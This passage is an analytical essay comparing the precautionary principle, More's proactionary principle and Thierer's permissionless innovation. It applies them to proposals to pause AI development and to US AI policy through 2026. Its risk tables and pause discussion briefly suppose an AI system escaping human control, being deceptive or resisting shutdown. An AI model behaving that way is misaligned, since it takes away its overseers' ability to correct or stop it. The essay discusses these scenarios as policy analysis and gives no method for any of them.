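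The availability heuristic can also make people too relaxed about a danger that doesn't come easily to mind. People who live on flood plains, for example, are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Sunstein accepts that short-sightedness and unrealistic optimism may lead officials to neglect real hazards. Showing that a particular fear is exaggerated therefore requires evidence about the danger itself, not just evidence that people are prone to bias.

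### Whether it refutes the principle that governments use

Sunstein agrees that his argument refutes only the strong form of the precautionary principle, and he calls the weak form a truism that reasonable people already accept. But he cites a poll in which nearly one in five Americans said that nobody should take costly steps on global warming "until we are sure" it is a problem. If so many people reject the truism, it seems worth stating. Steel gives the weak form a more definite role, which is to rule out any decision method that scientific uncertainty can stall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this counts against cost-benefit analysis when nobody can supply the probabilities it needs.

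Other defenders think the strong form can survive if it is stated more carefully. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defines it as a presumption in favor of regulation when a product poses *serious* threats, which the product's maker can overcome with evidence. He notes that some American law already works this way, such as the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. A legislature could, he adds, let the maker overcome the presumption by proving that the benefits exceed the costs. He concedes that the strong form would be a poor rule if applied to every risk a society faces.

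This is a good answer to the charge of literal paralysis. The drug agency can act because the law requires the company to justify selling the drug, and doesn't require anyone to prove that patients can safely wait. But drug approval is also one of Sunstein's main examples, because some patients die while they wait. To judge whether the law puts the burden of proof on the right side, one would still have to compare those deaths with the deaths that testing prevents.

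A threshold of evidence or severity does not solve the problem by itself either. Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the harm from the precaution also crosses the threshold. He rejects two other solutions. One is to apply the principle only to the danger people have in mind, so that a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection can ignore the growth of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a serious and plausible harm. The other relies on the common moral view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a government that regulates is acting, so it causes the harms of its regulation.

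A more promising reply is that the risks on the two sides are rarely equal, so a regulator can rank them. The encyclopedia makes this point against Sunstein, and Steel turns it into a test, under which a precaution is justified only if the version of the precautionary principle that supports it does not also count against it. Among the precautions that pass, the regulator should prefer the cheaper ones.

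Sunstein's arsenic figures show how this might work. Suppose the rule is to act against anything that may plausibly kill at least 50 people a year. The old limit might kill 112, so the rule supports changing it, and it allows the new limit because the cost of that limit might kill only about 29. (This leaves out deaths from private wells, for which Sunstein gives no number.) But with a threshold of 20 deaths, the rule would forbid both limits. Someone has to choose the threshold, and they probably couldn't choose well without looking at the risks on both sides.

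Sunstein argues that such amendments bring the principle closer to his own position. He calls the ranking of risks a "sensible and substantial refashioning" of the principle, and says that the more its defenders amend it, the more it resembles an ordinary weighing of benefits and costs. He and his more careful critics are fairly close on this point, but they disagree about what to do when nobody can weigh benefits and costs with confidence. Sachs would leave the burden on whoever creates the risk, especially when the gravity of the harm is very uncertain. In his 2003 article, Sunstein offers no substitute rule, only the advice to consider all the effects of a decision. Mandel and Gathii, who reviewed *Laws of Fear* in *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, accept much of his criticism but think his proposals leave the problems of cost-benefit analysis unsolved.

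Another defense of precaution is that it is fair, because it protects the people least able to protect themselves. Sunstein accepts this for climate change, where poor countries may suffer most from a problem that rich ones caused. But he thinks the principle is an unreliable way to help the poor. His example is the European limit on aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen in some crops. Analysts expected the limit to prevent about one death a year in Europe while cutting African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe by 64 percent.

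### Applying the argument to an AI pause

Suppose governments agreed to a two-year ban on companies training any AI model more capable than today's. Both the ban and continued development would carry risks of the kinds Sunstein describes.

| | Risks of pausing | Risks of proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits lost | Medicines and other discoveries come later, and some people die waiting | Researchers have less time to make systems safe before more capable ones exist |
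| New dangers | Developers who ignore the pause, perhaps less careful ones, take the lead; others stockpile computing power and advance abruptly when it ends | Someone uses a more capable model to kill on a large scale; a system escapes human control |
| Economic harm | Slower growth, with whatever effect that has on health | Damage from accidents, and lost income for people whose jobs disappear |

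Someone who demands a pause merely because an AI catastrophe is possible is relying on the strong form of the precautionary principle, so Sunstein's objection applies. It also applies to someone who rejects a pause merely because it might delay a cure or help a reckless rival. That person is applying the same principle to the pause and considering only the risks of pausing. Many supporters of a pause avoid the objection because they compare the risks of both options and argue that those of proceeding are greater.

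Whether the pause would save lives overall depends on numbers that nobody has, as an invented example shows. Suppose the pause causes a two-year delay in treatments that would save a million lives a year, so 2 million people die. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the pause saves more lives than it loses on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 4,000. That is a small change, and many people who worry about AI would expect a larger one. But if the pause gives the lead to careless developers, it might raise the chance of extinction as well as delaying the treatments. The paralysis argument doesn't help decide whether the pause is more likely to lower the chance of extinction or raise it.

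*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses AI directly. It warns that trying to eliminate the worst case may be a mistake if this is very costly, gives up large benefits or even "miracles", or creates new risks whose likelihood is also unknown. Sunstein accepts that policy should sometimes be based on the worst case, but a pause in AI development might have all of these effects. He also notes that waiting can allow people to estimate a previously unknown danger, but that delay has drawbacks. It is unclear how much anyone would learn during a pause. Researchers could study existing models more thoroughly, but they might not discover how a more capable model behaves until somebody builds one.

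Sunstein's objection to default rules also applies to people who want AI developed freely. He rejects the precautionary principle, but he does not accept Wildavsky's preference for resilience either, describing it as a rule of thumb in favor of inaction. "Some systems are resilient, but many are not", he writes, and relying on the rule can lead to deadly errors. Kaivanto (2025) takes a compatible view of AI policy in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, arguing that the weak forms of the two principles do not conflict so long as governments count the losses from restricting something harmless as well as the damage from allowing something harmful.

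A fair comparison would also include more than two options. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), for instance, favors rules for particular uses of AI over general ones. In 2003 Sunstein suggested matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Under this approach, a government unsure about a pause could start by funding safety research and requiring companies to publish their test results. Both cost far less than a pause and would help the government judge whether one was needed.

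## More's proactionary principle

Sunstein's 2003 article criticized the precautionary principle without offering a rule to replace it. The following year, Max More proposed one, the proactionary principle. More is a philosopher and a founder of modern transhumanism, whose supporters want people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging. His principle protects the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. But it also gives priority to preventing irreversible harm, which could support some precaution about AI.

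### From a biotechnology summit to a book chapter

The Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organization that More chaired, held its Vital Progress Summit in 2004. The keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the aging researcher Aubrey de Grey and the science writer Ronald Bailey. Biotechnology had influential critics at the time. One example in Holbrook and Briggle's *Knowing and acting* (2013) is the President's Council on Bioethics, which in 2003 had treated performance enhancement as a threat to human autonomy. More based his draft *The Proactionary Principle* largely on the summit's discussions. In it, he called the precautionary principle a favorite tool of opponents of medical biotechnology and genetically modified crops.

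Most of More's six objections to precaution resemble Wildavsky's or Sunstein's, but one draws on the common law, which holds people liable for injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. More compared precaution to a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops someone from acting before a trial, except that no court hears the case and nobody pays compensation if the order does harm. That is a real asymmetry, although officials who wrongly allow a dangerous product rarely pay compensation either.

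More revised the text at least twice in 2005. The first draft had seven components and dealt only with what people should do when someone proposes a restriction. The July version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), also covers the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy technologies. It gives the number of components as nine but lists ten, and the new ones mostly concern forecasting methods, openness and later review. In November, More sent a mailing list an "almost-final" version, also titled *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which added a component on respecting people's different values.

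The principle later became a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), an anthology More co-edited. The chapter's subtitle, "Optimizing Technological Outcomes", and its place in the part of the book on decision-making suggest that he saw the principle as a method for making decisions as well as a defense of freedom. The principle had little official influence, at least at first, and Holbrook and Briggle noted in 2013 that no official policy cited it. Adam Thierer later used the term in his case for permissionless innovation.

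### The ten components

In the November 2005 version, the components are roughly these:

1. Guard the freedom to innovate, and put the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions.
2. Use objective methods, with published forecasting procedures, disinterested experts and review panels.
3. Compare all reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing, and count the opportunities lost by giving up a technology.
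4. Consider the interests of everyone affected, and let them contribute.
5. Use methods no more complex than necessary.
6. Rank threats by a set of priorities.
7. Keep restrictions proportionate to the probable harm.
8. Let people make their own tradeoffs where feasible.
9. Treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones.
10. Set a trigger for revisiting the decision once conditions may have changed.

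A careful supporter of precaution could accept most of this list, and the European Commission already asked for several of the same things in its guidance of 2000. The main disagreement is over the burden of proof.

More argues that because the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, those who want to limit it should bear the burden of proof. The premise is plausible, but it doesn't establish the conclusion on its own. Safety is valuable too, so a supporter of precaution could use the same reasoning to put the burden on innovators. Neither More nor Hawaii's SB 2572, which put the burden on innovators, specified how much proof is enough.

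The requirement to count forgone benefits is easier to defend. Officials must estimate both what people lose by abandoning a technology, including losses that are delayed or spread over many people, and the dangers of whatever people use instead. Econlib (2007), which endorsed the principle, found that More's whole discussion rested on an appreciation of opportunity cost. More thought widespread precaution would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays, among other things.

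Officials who have already counted these losses, though, may count them twice if they also presume in favor of innovation. Wildavsky's objection to adding a margin for caution after weighing the risks applies equally to a margin for innovation. More could answer that the presumption applies only where the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, which would be reasonable for most products. But evidence is missing on some of the most important questions about catastrophic AI risk, so the presumption would often decide the outcome.

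The proportionality component allows restrictions only if the potential harm has "both significant probability and severity". Suppose one technology has a one-in-two chance of killing 100 people, and another has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 million. The expected death tolls are 50 and 10,000. If one in 1,000 is not a significant probability, officials may restrict the first technology but not the second, even though the second's expected death toll is 200 times higher. This is probably not what More intended, since he also favored measures proportionate to both the probability and the size of the harm. A more sensible reading is that the worse the harm, the lower the probability that counts as significant.

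If the activity has benefits, More also discounts its harms according to how feasible it is for people to adapt to them. Nobody can adapt to extinction, so it would get no discount.

### Whether the ranking supports precaution about AI

The ranking of threats applies when officials choose among measures against unwanted side effects. In the November version, they should give priority to:

- human and other intelligent life over other species
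- non-lethal threats to human health over threats to the environment alone, within reasonable limits
- immediate threats over distant ones
- known and proven threats over hypothetical ones
- more certain threats over less certain ones, and irreversible or persistent impacts over transient ones

Human extinction and a permanent loss of control over AI would threaten human life and be irreversible. But an AI catastrophe is hypothetical and uncertain, and in 2005 it seemed distant. More didn't explain what to do when the criteria conflict. If officials apply them in strict order, irreversibility comes last and matters little except to break ties. That can't be right, because it would put a mild but immediate rash ahead of a distant threat to millions of lives. A reader commenting on Econlib's post suggested adding "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal), since the wording could otherwise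 be "dangerously misleading".

More also told officials to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, which gives the clause on irreversible harm more force. A permanent loss is usually much larger than a temporary one, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could be worth a great deal. (Keeping options open may have a further value of its own.)

On this reading, the clause supports some precaution about AI, but not restrictions based on a mere possibility of harm, because their supporters must still show that the probability is significant. It most strongly supports measures that are cheap compared with the harm they might prevent, such as safety research and testing before release. This brings More fairly close to the Rio Declaration, except that the declaration doesn't put the burden of proof on either side.

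### Fuller and Lipinska's version

In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), the sociologist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska went further than More. They made the principle a foundation of transhumanism, treated risk as an opportunity and accepted more risk to individuals.

Fuller had developed some of these ideas in papers from 2012, which Holbrook and Briggle discuss. He expected the division between precautionary and proactionary people to dominate this century's politics. He wanted a welfare state that rewards citizens for taking risks and protects them from the consequences, and he trusted the state with this more than he trusted corporations, which put profit first. He admired the "moral entrepreneur", someone who turns a crisis, often one she caused, into a chance to learn.

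The welfare state partly answers Short's fairness objection to Wildavsky, because it would look after people whom the trials harm. But it can't compensate the dead, and it can help the living only if it survives the trial. In an article for IEET, a transhumanist institute, Fuller linked the principle to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's idea that countries industrialize faster if they can learn from those that went first. But latecomers can learn only from failures that they survive, such as factory accidents in a neighboring country, and not from an AI catastrophe that kills their own populations too.

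### How much to know before acting

Holbrook and Briggle think the proactionary and precautionary principles differ less than More suggests. They see both as views about how much people should know before they act, and place them on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. They point out that nobody seriously proposes the extremes, a "cartoon version" of proaction that ignores all risks and one of precaution that blocks every innovation. More wanted to let a thousand flowers bloom and then inspect them for infestation. Holbrook and Briggle extend his metaphor by describing precaution as inspecting the seeds before sowing.

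Their main example is hydraulic fracturing, in which companies inject fluid into a well at high pressure to release more oil or gas. The first trial, in 1947, used thickened gasoline and had unimpressive results. In 1949 companies treated 332 wells, and average production rose by 75 percent. The engineers had known enough about output to justify more trials, but they couldn't tell from that what the chemicals might do to groundwater. So the kind of knowledge matters as well as the amount. An AI company may similarly know how well a model writes software without knowing how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it.

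Holbrook and Briggle also warn that people can use either principle to justify what they already wanted. For example, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, is precautionary about hydraulic fracturing but proactionary about wind and solar power. They would rather discuss the "burden of risk" than the burden of proof. The burden of risk covers who should reduce the uncertainty, who should bear which harms and who should mitigate them. Holbrook and Briggle would settle these questions case by case, with supporters and opponents both taking part.

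This would improve many decisions, but it doesn't remove the need for a default. If the two sides still disagree after considering all the available evidence, the product either goes ahead or doesn't. The scale also depends on people being able to get the knowledge before they act, which may not be possible with AI models more capable than any yet built.

### More on AI risk and proposals to pause

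More discussed AI directly in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. The futurist David Wood, who wrote a critical response, reports in *The rise of AI* (2023) that the essay took eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan, all of which would supposedly have to hold for AI to cause a catastrophe. For example, the AI would have to be uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. Multiplying the probabilities of such conditions produces a small number. If each has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is one in 256.

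Wood objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between systems, so the probabilities should be added. A full estimate would multiply the probabilities of the steps within each route to catastrophe and then combine the routes. Ten independent routes with a chance of one in 256 each would give about a 4 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. The eight conditions are also unlikely to be independent, since an AI that can improve itself is probably harder to control. If each condition has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all eight hold is about 17 percent.

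In a comment on Wood's post, More said that multiplying had made him uneasy and that he had listed obstacles to disaster instead. He still thought this approach mostly suited the specific "AI doom" scenario, but agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks.

More denied that he wanted AI as quickly as possible without safety measures. He said his essay listed measures that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing. He wanted to hold creators and users accountable through liability, product recalls, contracts and insurance. But he opposed a central Department of AI because he thought agencies' incentives and their capture by special interests make such regulation harmful, and he gave American nuclear regulation as an example.

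More's preference for liability follows from his principle, which favors compensation over prohibition. His objection to a central regulator is harder to derive, because the principle requires officials to consider all reasonable alternatives, and a central regulator is one of them. Officials should include evidence about the regulator's incentives in that comparison, but More's claim that this kind of regulation is "practically always" harmful nearly decides the outcome beforehand. Wood suggested allowing errors that cause local harm but treating a risk of global "ruin" differently. More replied that this point needed a longer discussion. His clause on irreversible impacts gives him a reason to agree, at least in part.

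More has since argued against two analogies used to support a pause: the fear that the first nuclear test, Trinity, would ignite the atmosphere, and the ban on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to the summary of his late-2025 post in Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts*, he says both cases involved small, controllable systems and quantifiable risks, whereas AI is "global, diffuse, and inherently uncertain". This is a fair reason to expect a pause to be harder to enforce than the CFC ban. But the uncertainty favors going ahead only if the burden of proof is already on those who want to stop. Physicists could calculate that the atmosphere would not ignite, and if nobody can do a similar calculation for advanced AI, its developers have less reason for confidence than the physicists had.

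In January 2026, More debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a global halt to the development of superintelligent AI. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More stressed the risk of not using artificial general intelligence, which might save people now alive from dying of aging. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky answers that "now or never" is a false dichotomy, because people can take the time to build the technology properly and enjoy its benefits later.

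That is true for humanity as a whole, but some people alive today would die during the delay. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a two-year pause would result in 120 million deaths, or 1.5 percent of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points to save lives on average. That is far more than the one in 4,000 in the earlier example of a pause.

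This calculation favors More as much as possible, since it assumes that AI would end all death as soon as it arrived. Aging is a known threat, but an AI cure for it is as hypothetical as an AI catastrophe, and More's principle requires objective forecasts of both. A pause with a fixed end date would fit the principle better than a permanent ban, because governments would have to reconsider it. Its supporters would still have to show that the danger was probable enough to justify a pause, and that a less burdensome measure would not reduce it as much.

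## Permissionless innovation, from internet policy to AI policy

More's principle had little effect on officials, but a similar idea had shaped American internet policy since the 1990s. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst now at the free-market R Street Institute, turned that policy into a general doctrine called permissionless innovation. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) treats permissionless innovation and More's proactionary principle as two names for one concept. Thierer's version matters more for AI regulation because he worked out what should replace rules and because the federal government nearly adopted it.

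### The internet precedent

Thierer (2017), in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, could not find who coined the phrase "permissionless innovation", though people sometimes credit Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral who said it was easier to ask forgiveness than permission. The phrase fits the internet's open design. The network carries packets of data regardless of which service they belong to, so a programmer can offer a new service to anyone online without permission from the companies that run the cables.

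For years the government mostly refused to allow commercial use of the internet. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) quotes a 1982 handbook warning students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that commercial use of the ARPAnet, the government network from which the internet grew, was considered illegal. Officials opened the internet to commerce in the early 1990s, and web browsers, online shops and search engines soon followed. Thierer counts everything people went without in the meantime as an opportunity cost of the ban.

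Congress and the Clinton administration then chose to regulate the new industry lightly. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 did not extend the rules for older media to the internet, and its Section 230 protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. In 1997 the administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* said "the private sector should lead" and told governments to avoid undue restrictions. A year later, Congress blocked discriminatory taxes on the internet.

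Thierer credits these choices with America's lead in digital technology. In a 2025 speech, published by the R Street Institute as *Winning the AI Future*, he says the United States and Europe started out roughly equal and 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are now American. Policy probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much, because American companies also had more venture capital and a huge market with one main language.

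Section 230 also complicates the lesson. Thierer generally wants courts to deal with harm after it happens, but Section 230 kept many such cases from succeeding, and he thinks today's internet would probably not exist without it. The 1990s are therefore evidence for combining light regulation with limited liability, and much weaker evidence about light regulation with full liability.

### A default for every technology

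Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) made the case for "comprehensive technological freedom". The expanded second edition, published two years later, applies the internet's default to technologies such as drones, driverless cars, 3-D printing and medical devices. One of his examples is the volunteers who make artificial hands for children on 3-D printers. Artificial limbs are medical devices in the traditional regulatory sense, but Thierer reports that few of the people making them ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission. He contrasts this freedom with the FDA's 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test.

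His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can reliably predict how people will use a new technology or what problems it will cause.
2. A government that bases policy on the worst case prevents the experiments that could lead to the best one.
3. People learn from failures and usually adapt to new technology.
4. Existing law, education and voluntary standards can deal with most harms that do appear, and they cost less than new rules.
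5. Governments should therefore allow innovation by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society.

Much of this comes from Wildavsky, whose book Thierer cites on the value of learning from failure. The fourth step is Thierer's main addition. He insists that the doctrine is "not an absolutist position" and accepts precautionary rules where a benefit-cost analysis supports them.

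### What takes the place of rules

Thierer relies first on existing law, starting with liability after harm. Trespass and "Peeping Tom" laws can deal with a drone hovering outside a bedroom window. If a company breaks its promises, customers can sue for breach of contract, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. The commission can call a practice unfair only if it finds that consumers suffered a substantial injury they could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh the injury. Special rules on health, financial and children's data would stay in place. Thierer said in his 2025 speech that the country has 441 federal agencies and that many leading regulators already oversee AI in their own fields.

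Thierer would add several informal tools. Schools can teach children to behave sensibly online, and governments can run publicity campaigns like Smokey Bear's warnings about forest fires. Companies can design products for privacy and security from the start. The International Association for Privacy Professionals grew from a few hundred members in 2000 to almost 14,000 in 2013 as companies hired people to do this work. If a rule still proves necessary, he prefers disclosure to restriction. He also wants regulators to weigh the costs of each rule beforehand, review it later and remove it once it is outdated.

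For AI, he particularly emphasizes soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and guidance without legal force. In his 2022 draft, he praised the voluntary risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then writing. NIST wanted the framework to address new risks as they emerged instead of listing every known risk in advance.

These tools work best when the people at risk can protect themselves or when the company has a strong reason to prevent the harm. Education can help a teenager recognize a scam, but it can't protect her from a pathogen that a stranger made with the help of AI. Voluntary standards similarly do little about a developer who ignores them. That may be tolerable if 19 of 20 companies follow a privacy standard, but it is much less so if the twentieth company's model could cause a catastrophe.

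### The exception for extreme harms

Thierer added a section to the second edition on when precaution makes sense, because that was the main question people had asked about the first. He writes there that the threat of "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm" could require "at least a light version of the precautionary principle". He has since restated this exception, including in the R Street paper *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023). His wording of the exception varies, even within the book.

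| Where | Conditions | How they are joined |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 book, main statement | Tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic | Listed in a row, which reads as "and" |
| 2016 book, table beside it | The same four, plus "highly probable" | Not stated |
| 2016 book, end of the chapter | Immediate, irreversible, catastrophic | "Or" |
| 2022 draft and 2023 paper | All five, plus "directly threatening to life and limb" | "Or" |

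The exception is much narrower if all the conditions must hold together. The main statement suggests that they must, and Thierer adds that the exception is for "the most unambiguously worst-case scenarios that meet those criteria". But his own examples don't meet every condition. He mentions government restrictions on uranium and bazookas. A store of uranium is no immediate threat to a city, since someone would first have to enrich it and build a bomb. A bazooka can kill people at once, but hardly enough of them to count as a catastrophe on the same scale. In 2022 he suggested that police use of some algorithmic profiling might already qualify. Profiling can seriously harm innocent people, but a court can usually release someone the police wrongly arrested.

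Reading "or" literally doesn't work either, because it would justify precaution against kitchen knives, which threaten life and limb, and tattoos, which are more or less irreversible. The most sensible reading treats the conditions as factors to weigh, so the case for precaution gets stronger as more of them apply. Thierer's 2023 wording supports this, since he calls precautionary restraints "most justifiable" when the harms have these features. Anyone who uses the exception as a strict checklist therefore requires more than Thierer does when he applies it.

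### Whether catastrophic AI risk could qualify in time

Some of the conditions are much easier to establish in advance than others.

| Condition | Misuse, such as an AI-assisted pandemic | Permanent loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Yes | Yes |
| Irreversible | For the dead, though society might recover | Yes |
| Tangible | Yes | Yes, if it leads to physical harm |
| Highly probable | Disputed, but tests of a model's abilities provide some evidence | Disputed, with less direct evidence |
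| Immediate | Perhaps, once people can get a capable model | Unknown |

The first three conditions concern the kind of harm, and people can judge them by thinking through what the event would involve. Probability and immediacy are harder to judge, because experts disagree about how likely the event is and when it would happen. Thierer's table puts harms with a "distant / unclear timeline" on the side where precaution generally doesn't make sense. On a strict reading, catastrophic AI risk would therefore fail the test until the danger was close and obvious.

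Convincing evidence could easily arrive too late. Suppose a government needs a year to pass a restriction and start enforcing it. If the evidence arrives a month before the catastrophe, the exception applies, but the restriction takes effect eleven months after the catastrophe. By the time the evidence arrives, people may have copied the model onto thousands of computers, or a system may already be resisting attempts to shut it down.

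The problem also arises outside AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, observes that the benefits of innovation tend to be concrete and immediate, unlike its harms. A test based on immediate, tangible harm will therefore tend to favor innovation even when the eventual harm exceeds the benefit.

But Thierer has a good reason to include these conditions, because they answer Wildavsky and Weiner's worry about limitless nightmares. The required probability could fall as the harm gets worse, as in More's proportionality rule. Officials could also ask how much time is left to act instead of how soon the harm will come. On this reading, the exception could cover a model that, in a controlled test, had helped novices with the hard steps of making a pathogen, even if no one had yet misused it. It would not cover general unease about what companies might build in ten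 years.

### Thierer's answer on existential risk

The 2023 paper responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Thierer answers that this doesn't automatically make precaution the right default. He cites Bostrom's own view that stopping technological development would require nearly ending inventive activity everywhere in the world. Thierer thinks this is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe.

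This is a strong reply to someone who wants to stop all technology, but Bostrom, as Thierer explains, proposes only "limited curtailments", which would slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people. Thierer agrees that the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons are precedents for this. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 when he wrote. He doubts that anyone can tell how much of the success was due to treaties and how much to the cost of building the weapons. He expects AI to be harder to contain because software costs little to copy.

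He applies the exception to "killer robots". He says everyone would agree that these weapons pose tangible, irreversible and catastrophic risks and may need some precautionary regulation, but he doesn't ask whether the harm is highly probable. He is much more doubtful about controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. He argues that computer code, unlike drones, is not "tangible and trackable".

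The book used "tangible" to describe harm that was physical rather than psychological, but the 2023 paper also uses it to describe technology that inspectors can find. Mass death caused by software would be as tangible, in the book's sense, as mass death caused by drones. Thierer's point about code is about enforcement, and he is partly right, because a government can't easily recall a model that people have downloaded. But training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialized chips in large data centers, which inspectors could find.

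Enforcement is also his main objection to a pause. He thinks no major power will restrain itself while its rivals advance, that a global regulator is unlikely to work, and that trying to force one on other countries could lead to conflict or even war. He would rely on constant communication between governments, agreements among small groups of countries, and standards from professional bodies. He also suggests a semi-official international AI organization modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could publish best practices and perhaps certify developers that follow them. But the atomic agency's inspectors also check whether countries are keeping binding promises not to build nuclear weapons, and a body that only certified volunteers would lack this power.

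### Objections to the doctrine

Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University criticized permissionless innovation in a white paper, which Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* summarizes. They object that opponents of precaution caricature it as hostility to technology and offer a false choice between innovation and regulation. They also object that the doctrine treats regulation as the enemy even though minimally regulated AI has already caused social and democratic harms.

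The complaint that Thierer caricatures the precautionary principle is partly fair. His book defines it as curtailing innovations until developers prove that those innovations "will not cause any harm", which is stricter than most official versions. But strict versions do exist. Hawaii's SB 2572 demanded affirmative proof of safety, and Thierer cites legal scholars who have proposed treating some AI as unlawful by default.

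Rosner and Bakir argue that the choice is false, pointing to the European Union's draft AI regulation. It would have banned a few practices, such as harmful subliminal manipulation, while leaving many other systems to voluntary codes of conduct and disclosure. The example is somewhat favorable to their case, because the draft also required checks before companies could sell high-risk systems, though companies could do most of these checks themselves. Still, it shows that one law can use different defaults for different products. Thierer accepts that many hybrids exist, but says the important question is which default a government starts from.

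The internet was also an unusually favorable case for permissionless innovation. When an early website failed, its owners lost money and its users went elsewhere. Few failures could hurt millions of people at once, and programmers could usually repair the damage. The same policy may work badly for a technology whose worst failures are permanent.

Defenders draw a different lesson from the internet. Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at the Cato Institute, argues in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) that the internet's history shows how hard it is to predict what people will do with a technology. He writes that no lawmaker 30 years ago expected the internet to produce thriving online commerce and so many small businesses. This is a good argument against banning a technology on the grounds that nobody can yet see its benefits. But if officials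 can't foresee the benefits, they probably can't foresee all the harms either, and we can't tell from the internet's record whether AI's benefits or harms will be larger.

### From the moratorium to the Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration's position was close to Thierer's. In a speech in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI and that excessive regulation might kill the industry as it was taking off, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

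Republicans in Congress tried to protect that approach from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

The proposal fits awkwardly with a doctrine that values decentralized experiments, since state laws are experiments too. If Colorado passes a bad AI law, other states can learn from it. Thierer replied in his August 2025 speech that without a national framework, a handful of states would in effect set AI policy for the whole country, as California has done with environmental standards. He has a point about rules on how companies build models, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. His argument is weaker for rules on how a local hospital or employer uses AI.

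The White House published its AI Action Plan later that July. Thierer said it "generally embraces permissionless innovation" and praised its "try-first" approach, but he wanted Congress to override the worst state laws. In March 2026 the administration outlined a national legislative framework, which Londoño describes as light-touch and friendly to innovation. By June a draft federal bill included a narrower version of the moratorium. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the bill would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, including safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, but left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

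### The turn of mid-2026

The administration lost its confidence when models became very good at hacking. Londoño attributes the change to systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can quickly find and exploit software weaknesses and might let an amateur launch a large cyberattack. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like a drug. This was the strong form of the precautionary principle, which the administration had campaigned against. The White House soon walked back his comments.

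The Trump administration then took a less formal approach. Its June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, notes that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

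On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Tech Policy Press reports that White House officials at first refused to restore access unless Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. That condition resembles what Wildavsky called "trial without error." After two weeks of negotiation, the department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls entirely.

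The government returned to voluntary agreements in the fall. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI). Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

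The accord is formally the kind of soft law Thierer recommends, but companies signed it a few months after the government took a rival's models off the market, so it's hard to know how voluntary it was. The Lawfare analysis concludes that the June order and the export controls amount in practice to a licensing system.

### How advocates responded

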